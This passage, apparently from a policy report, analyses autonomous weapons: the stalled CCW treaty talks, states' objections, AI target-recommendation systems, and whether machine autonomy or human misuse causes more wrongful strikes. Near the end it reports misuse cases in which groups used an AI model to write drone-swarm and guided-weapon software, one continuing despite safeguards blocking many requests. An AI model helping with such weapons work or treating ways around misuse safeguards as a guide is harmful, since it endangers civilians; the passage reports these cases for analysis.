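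Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the loss of requirements that autonomous weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what the weapons did. According to Brazil and the Red Cross, the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had also been removed, along with the requirements for a new legal review after a system is modified and for a person to authorise major changes to its mission or targets. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced many of the changes at the last minute. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

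These clauses dealt most directly with immaturity, because they would have made an unknown error rate a reason not to use a weapon. The chair told the meeting that the report still calls for users to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a commander who understands that a drone is unreliable could still launch it.

The report does contain the first definition of these weapons that the Convention's members have agreed on. It also confirms that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and said the group had needed more time for topics such as reviewing modified systems.

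### The November conference

Support for binding rules was broad before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour worldwide and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. It has a reason to count generously, but Ireland also told the preparatory meeting that a majority of the Convention's members had called for negotiations.

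Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

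The conference lost time at the start because Russia blocked the agenda. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The mandate then shrank from day to day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces its successive versions.

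| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
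| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms had been removed by 3:30. Jurist reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

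The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. The change of verb probably matters less than the night spent on it suggests. Russia or the United States could have blocked a protocol even if there had been a mandate to negotiate one, because the Convention works by consensus. The experts also now have to write an instrument, whereas before they could only list elements for one.

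The other deletions are more serious. The members have not committed to banning anything or to making the text binding. A government that opposes a treaty can take part for two years, weaken the draft, as happened in September, and then agree to it only as guidelines.

### The opponents' reasons

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

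The claim that existing law is enough is partly right. If the attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station had no military purpose, it was already illegal without a new treaty. But under existing law, investigators have to establish what the planners knew and expected. If a rule allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects such as tanks and radars, investigators could check a captured drone's code for prohibited target types. Russia is reportedly using such drones, so it has an interest in keeping the rules general. If each state can choose its own form of control, it is harder for states to accuse each other of having too little.

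The United States prefers voluntary norms. At the preparatory meeting it argued that states first need to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. It proposed more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These are reasonable suggestions, since hardly any delegation has a full range of lawyers, engineers and officers. Norway replied that negotiators can settle such questions as they go, with experts meeting alongside them, as happened in the talks on unexploded munitions in the early 2000s. After 12 years of discussion, Norway has the better case, because a deadline and a text would give specialists definite questions to answer.

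India was concerned that a treaty might stigmatise a fast-changing technology or hold back legitimate research. Stigma may also explain why governments resist a protocol they would be free not to join. If most other countries banned a kind of weapon, those that kept it could face pressure from allies and suppliers. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, opposed using the experts' work as the basis for any binding treaty.

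Several opponents may also expect to need these weapons. If Ukraine kept a treaty that Russia ignored, Ukraine's drones would depend on radio links that Russia can jam. This is a good reason to allow drones that find and attack tanks without a radio link, as the Red Cross's proposals appear to do, but a weaker reason to reject a duty to test them.

### Software that recommends targets

The talks do not cover most AI decision-support systems. Under the experts' definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it can attack without human intervention. An officer's approval of each target counts as intervention, even if it takes 20 seconds. Lavender and the Gospel, as both the Israeli military and its critics describe them, therefore fall outside the talks, as does Maven in the way US forces used it before the Minab strike.

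If a treaty placed strict duties on autonomous weapons and none on decision support, a force could avoid the duties by having somebody press a button before the weapon fires. The chair's reading of the definition might close part of this gap, because it depends on what a system can do. Software that is linked to a launcher and can fire by itself in one mode would arguably count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew has chosen another mode. But a program that only sends people lists of targets would still fall outside the definition.

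The limits on speed and scale that Human Rights Watch wants for military AI would cover such programs. In Gaza, they would have limited the number of names an officer could approve in a day. The two limits that the Red Cross proposed in August are for autonomous weapons and would not suit these programs well. A ban on software that nominates people, for example, would also rule out an attack on an enemy commander whom analysts had investigated for weeks.

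States could easily extend other parts of the December draft, such as those on realistic tests, training and measures against automation bias, to any software that proposes targets. The draft's clause on automation bias applies only to autonomous weapons, although the officers most exposed to that bias are those who receive recommendations all day. None of these duties would have corrected the Minab database, so rules for decision support would also need to cover how old the data is and who checks it.

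SIPRI (2025) suggests that states may be missing an opportunity to link decision support with autonomous weapons. But adding decision support to the Geneva talks would give states another subject to disagree on in a forum that decides by consensus. Governments have instead discussed military AI in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In 2025 the Assembly's members backed a resolution to hold a three-day meeting on military AI in 2026. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

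### Voluntary declarations and a treaty made elsewhere

Political declarations can cover decision support as well as weapons, because governments that sign them take on no legal duties. The United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in 2023, and a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, has produced others. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, which SIPRI dates to February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. The later text was more practical, so some governments may prefer principles to instructions for applying them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* says the summits could still help smaller countries build expertise,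 even if the great powers stay away.

States that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the Convention. Groups of governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the Convention had produced too little for them. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, so a new process would have enough participants, though voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does.

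Singapore, which supports binding rules in principle, told the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using these weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against dividing the work among several forums, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. The landmine treaty partly supports both sides. It led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave.

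A treaty without the great powers would therefore do little about Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia or American ones over Iran. It could do more to keep autonomous weapons that target people from reaching police forces and armed groups, a danger the Red Cross raises. Many of the countries that would join could become buyers or transit points for such weapons, and some make the components. If they banned the weapons at home and controlled exports, they could slow the spread without waiting for Russia or the United States.

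## Is machine autonomy or human misuse the larger danger?

The Geneva talks focus on autonomous weapons, which makes sense if autonomy is the main danger. But a treaty on those weapons would leave much of the danger unaddressed if it comes mainly from people who use AI carelessly or for unlawful purposes.

Some people think autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Others think autonomy and misuse make each other worse, so nobody can say which is the larger danger.

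### The argument against autonomy

People who fear autonomy most usually rely on four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably predict what a machine-learning system will do in conditions unlike its training data.
2. Every copy of the software makes the same mistake, so one fault can affect thousands of weapons.
3. The weapons act too fast for people to correct them.
4. Competition pushes armed forces to remove people from decisions even when they know the risks.

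Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Maven as an example of unpredictability. Maven's image recognition was trained on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use for tracking refugees there until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. That failure delayed a monitoring task, but a weapon with the same fault might have attacked the wrong vehicles. An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have made an image model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on the stop sign.

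Shared errors are much more likely among machines running identical software than among people. Drones with the same model will all misread the same kind of tractor, whereas tired soldiers will tend to make different mistakes. An enemy who corrupts the training data can also plant an error in every copy of the model. People do sometimes share errors. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust their system, and the planners of the Minab strike all worked from one outdated entry.

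On speed, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard rescued the captain. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. Some of that research studied drivers in automated cars. Noticing a road hazard is easier than judging whether a man carrying a tube is a soldier, so seven seconds is probably too short for many targets.

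CSIS's finding that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decisions at the front gives some support to the premise about competition. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* suggests that weaker forces may add autonomy for a different reason, to offset the advantages of better-equipped opponents. A forum post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, argues that safety tends to lose out in any arms race because each side fears coming second.

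Competition is more likely to remove the checks that protect civilians than the ones that protect troops. Militaries have a reason to restrict a weapon that kills their own side, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003, but they have less to lose when the victims are foreign civilians.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons object on moral grounds that greater accuracy would not address. Hale (2026) reports in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls such weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a worldwide ban because he believes only humans should make life-and-death decisions.

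### The argument against the users

The opposing argument begins with the deadliest attacks so far. Officers formally approved the strikes in Gaza and Minab, and the reported failures were in the data, the checking and the orders. On this view, most wrongful attacks come from poor data, weak training, a lack of testing or unlawful aims, and would continue even if every weapon had a human operator.

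Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that the behaviour of people who work with AI may be a bigger risk than the AI's own behaviour. He describes an incident that CNN reported in September. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already airborne when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war.

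CNN does not explain how the analyst used the AI, so the software may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source. Her view only partly supports the case that misuse is the larger danger, because she thinks the tool makes the bad habit worse.

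Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, holds a blunter version of this view. In UTS's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, he accepts that autonomy could do "really spooky things" but is much more concerned about "very evil people using very basic AI". Luckey sells autonomous weapons, so he benefits if people blame the user. He is also describing malice rather than the carelessness that Keating and Schneider discuss.

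Careless misuse and deliberate misuse need different responses. Better training and more accurate software make a careless unit safer, but they make a force that wants to kill civilians more dangerous. Hehir points out that software good enough to tell friend from foe could also be used to hunt down particular people or groups.

Even operators with enormous budgets, not only poor countries or armed groups, can be careless with AI and less capable of using it safely. Chatham House warns that AI expertise is moving from the military to commercial firms, which could leave governments with too little of it and lead to unsafe systems, whether fully or partly autonomous. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault (2026), for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that some developers, in turn, work very far from any battlefield and do not necessarily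 realise how soldiers under stress will use their products.

### Who can build these weapons now

Still, misuse becomes more worrying as more groups gain access to the technology. RUSI judges that armed groups that want a crude autonomous weapon can already get the parts, software and expertise to build one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, says autonomous weapons are cheap and need little training to operate, and expects them to help terrorists and lone attackers.

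Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small freelance team in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real electronics, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. Anthropic does not think the team belonged to the Russian state, though the team had ties to a university and claimed government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic banned the team's accounts.

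The target categories in the team's recognition software fit the misuse view especially well. The team trained the software on footage of the fighting in Ukraine and divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic mentions no category for civilians. If there was none, the software would have had to label a farmer "enemy" or "friendly" even when it worked as intended.

The four weapons-development projects that Anthropic describes are weak evidence that AI lets unskilled people build weapons. In all four, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to work on guided weapons, but its rocket test appears to have failed. Claude seems to have saved the users labour more than it supplied expertise they lacked. Anthropic also sees only how people use its own models, so it cannot tell how common such projects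 are.

Simulations in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) suggest that AI is making drone guidance software easier to write. Models wrote this software for a simulated drone and revised it after each flight. With the best model, Claude Opus 5, the drone hit a brightly coloured parked car in 80 percent of launches, but its hit rate across all nine scenarios was only 20 percent. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or evading. With Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the overall hit rate was 1.6 percent. Anthropic expects further progress, although materials and manufacturing still limit what a group can build.

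In those tests, as with terminal guidance in Ukraine, someone had already marked the vehicle, so better software would help a careless group hit a target but not choose one. Finding people may also be getting cheaper. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from intelligence targeting comes from the cost of the analysts needed to search the available data. One of its models took about 11 minutes to assess a set of simulated social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read.

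The harm this spread could do depends on how many weapons a group can launch. The World Economic Forum (2022) published an argument that a few home-made autonomous weapons would differ little from the remote-controlled ones that armed groups can already use. Deaths in a single atrocity might rise from tens to hundreds, but the larger threat would be swarms able to kill tens of thousands of people or more.

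RUSI's *The Proliferation Risk of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* draws a similar contrast between crude and advanced weapons. Crude weapons are the most likely to spread. They are fragile and defenders can counter them, although Western forces lack enough layers of defence. Advanced weapons are more damaging to stability, but few states have the money and organisation to use them well. So for now, the least careful users probably can't cause the largest disasters.

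### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

A third position is that soldiers make so many mistakes that letting machines make some of their decisions would save lives. The World Economic Forum's *Weapons powered by artificial intelligence pose a frontier risk* (2021) asserts that machines err less often than human soldiers, though it adds that people can be held responsible. Luckey makes a version of this argument in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, saying there is "no moral high ground" in a landmine that cannot distinguish a school bus from Russian armour.

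He is right about landmines, since a mine that recognised the bus and stayed inactive would be safer than one that did not. But most proposed autonomous weapons would replace a soldier or a pilot, so a landmine is the wrong comparison.

Hill and Gerras (2024) point out in *Beyond Belief*, written for the US Army War College, that people want humans to outperform machines, and that this wish is not evidence that they do. The claim that machines make fewer mistakes also needs evidence. Showing this would require giving soldiers and a weapon the same targets, information and time, then counting the mistakes of both. No public study of this kind from combat seems to exist.

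Accounts by soldiers who shot the wrong people show at least what a machine would have to do better. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. They had been fighting for 20 hours when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

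Fatigue and fear, which machines don't experience, may have contributed. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his account, all the information he had supported the same conclusion. Software that used only those reports might have found no contradiction and reported higher confidence, much as the staff near Karbala reportedly became more confident in 2003 when two Patriot batteries agreed. It would have needed other information, such as a reliable record of where every Ranger was.

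His account therefore supports giving a commander an extra check, but gives little reason to let a weapon decide. Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat because soldiers have to judge intent, for example whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks such weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as the open ocean or controlled airspace. The Patriot accidents happened in the air, however, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that distinction.

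Other cases are more favourable to machines. The Vincennes's Aegis computer had the airliner's correct altitude while a crewman was calling out a false one. In Gaza, the officer known as B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. In both cases, though, the machine would have helped with only one particular human failing. Aegis could measure altitude, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Transformer doubts that technology alone will be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a modern battlefield, and most of the claimed benefit depends on that distinction.

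### Counting wrongful strikes

Even if machines make fewer mistakes per strike, they may make more in total if they let a force strike more often. In a hypothetical example, a force that carries out 100 strikes and gets 5 percent wrong makes 5 mistakes, while a faster force that carries out 1,000 and gets 2 percent wrong makes 20.

| | Strikes | Error rate | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
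| Slower force | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Faster force | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Faster force, with a reviewer who catches half the errors | 1,000 | 2% before review | 10 |
| Faster force, with a shared fault in one operation in ten | 1,000 | 20% in that operation, otherwise zero | 200 in that operation, otherwise none; 20 on average |

The faster force is more accurate, but it makes 20 wrongful strikes to the slower force's five because it strikes ten times as often. A reviewer who catches half of them still leaves ten. Getting down to five would require catching three in four, which is harder at higher volume because 50 hours of review time allows 30 minutes per strike for 100 strikes but only three minutes for 1,000.

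Correlation between errors does not change the average number of wrongful strikes, but it greatly affects how many can occur in a single operation. If each strike fails independently, the faster force will usually make between 11 and 29 wrongful strikes per operation. Suppose instead that all its errors come from one fault, such as a model that misreads vehicles in snow, and that this fault affects one operation in ten and spoils 20 percent of the strikes in it. Nine operations then have no wrongful strikes, and the tenth has 200. A force that tested the system in five operations would have a 59 percent chance of never seeing the fault.

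A reviewer who looks at the same labels from the same model may also catch none of the 200 wrongful strikes in that tenth operation. But a shared fault is easier to stop once someone has found it. About ten of the first 50 strikes would be wrongful, and a force that paused to examine the results would have a good chance of noticing. If it launched all 1,000 before assessing any, it could not stop the other 190. Shared errors are therefore most dangerous when strikes come quickly, and this is the strongest part of the argument against autonomy.

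The comparison changes if a force needs to destroy a fixed number of targets. To hit 950 real military targets, the slower method would take 1,000 strikes, 50 of them mistaken, while the faster one would take about 970, 19 of them mistaken. In that case the faster, more accurate system saves lives. So the third position depends on whether forces use accuracy and speed to finish sooner or to attack more targets.

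In recent wars, militaries seem to attack more targets when they use AI. Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war on Iran, more than in the first six months of bombing the Islamic State. The wars had different aims, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

Hehir also raises the problem of civilian deaths from lawful strikes, which the formula leaves out. The law weighs civilian harm separately for each strike, so a force with an error rate of zero could carry out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day and still kill thousands of civilians.

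Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, fear that wars will become more frequent once fewer soldiers die in them, with harmful results even if each war kills fewer civilians. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a forum post by Kyle Bogosian, counters that remote-controlled vehicles also keep soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomy would not remove the temptation to go to war. This is a fair objection, but autonomy would extend that protection to places where remote control fails, for example because of jamming. Bogosian admits that he cannot show that robots would reduce deaths. He argues that opponents have to show an increase, but it seems just as reasonable to ask for evidence from those who want to field the weapons.

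### How autonomy multiplies carelessness

The fourth position is that the question in this section's title has no clear answer. In the same invented figures, a careful force gets 2 percent of its strikes wrong and a careless one gets 5 percent.

| | Careful force (2%) | Careless force (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes | 2 wrongful | 5 wrongful |
| 1,000 strikes | 20 wrongful | 50 wrongful |

Carelessness adds 3 wrongful strikes when a force carries out 100 strikes and 30 when it carries out 1,000. A careless force carrying out 1,000 strikes makes 48 more wrongful strikes than a careful force carrying out 100. Carelessness alone would account for 3 of these and scale alone for 18. The remaining 27 occur only when a careless force also attacks on a large scale, so they can't be attributed entirely to either cause.

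Gisel takes roughly this view when he says AI is "amplifying the violation of the law" and accelerating mistakes. The Zaporizhzhia strike is a small example. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. People made that choice, and the drone's autonomy meant nobody could call off the attack.

However, attacks can reach a large scale without autonomous weapons, as they did in Gaza and Iran. The philosopher Peter Asaro told Scientific American that systems such as Lavender have "automated, essentially, the targeting element", even though they fall outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues against full autonomy, considers the spread of machine learning into more military tasks a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. This weakens any version of the autonomy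 view that depends on whether a person fires the weapon.

The two dangers can still be separated in some cases. No weapon selected the school in Minab on its own, and a correct database entry would have saved it whatever weapon was used. The opposite case would be a well-tested, carefully operated drone that attacks the wrong targets because of a fault no reasonable test would have found. Nobody has documented such a case well yet.

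### Evidence that would settle the dispute, and the remedies

Each view predicts something that armed forces could measure.

| View | Evidence that would support it | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy is the larger danger | Careful forces with well-tested weapons still make many wrongful strikes, or make them in sudden clusters | Ban or strictly limit weapons that choose their own targets |
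| Misuse is the larger danger | With the same equipment, units with better data and training make far fewer wrongful strikes | Better training, tests and data, export controls and prosecution |
| Machines err less than soldiers | Weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers with the same information, and the number of strikes does not rise to cancel the gain | Field autonomous weapons that pass such tests |
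| The dangers are inseparable | The gap between careful and careless units widens as automation increases | Limit speed and scale to what the force has tested and can check |

So far, human misuse accounts for far more deaths than machine autonomy. Three civilians are known by name to have died in an attack by a reportedly autonomous weapon, while the Minab strike alone killed at least 157 people. But forces have used very few autonomous weapons, so this comparison is weak evidence of how dangerous each use is. It also can't rule out a rare fault shared by many such weapons, which might not appear until thousands are in service.

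A ban would have the clearest effect on that risk, but states would find it hard to verify. Under a nuclear treaty, inspectors could tell two identical-looking missiles apart by measuring their neutron radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that no comparable measurement can show beforehand what harm an AI system might do. A drone's maker could also add autonomy later through a software update. Chatham House doubts that a military ban would be practical if civilians can buy equivalent technology. These problems make it much harder to prevent possession, but they matter less for punishing use, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code in drones that failed to explode.

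Remedies for misuse can start sooner. Keating reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This addresses a known fault, provided that the system has a newer source to check against. For weapons that might reach armed groups, *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018) proposes export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their rules on selling arms and sensitive technology. Russia is a member and decisions need consensus, so the proposal faces the same obstacle as the Geneva talks. Controls on finished weapons would also do little to restrict small computers and cameras that have many civilian uses.

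AI companies can block some of the work. Anthropic has added software that detects and stops requests related to weapons development. But its earlier safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests without stopping the project, and the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude. Developers can also download models and run them themselves, and no company can switch those models off. Blocking requests slows small groups but does nothing to stop a state that has its own engineers and wants to attack civilians.

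Limits on speed and scale would apply to careful and careless forces alike. For example, a commander might approve only as many strikes a day as the staff can check for 30 minutes each, and pause after the first 50 strikes with any new software to see what they hit. Defence against a missile attack would need an exception, like the one in the US directive. The limits would most disadvantage an army that has to attack many moving targets quickly, because some would escape while the staff were still checking.
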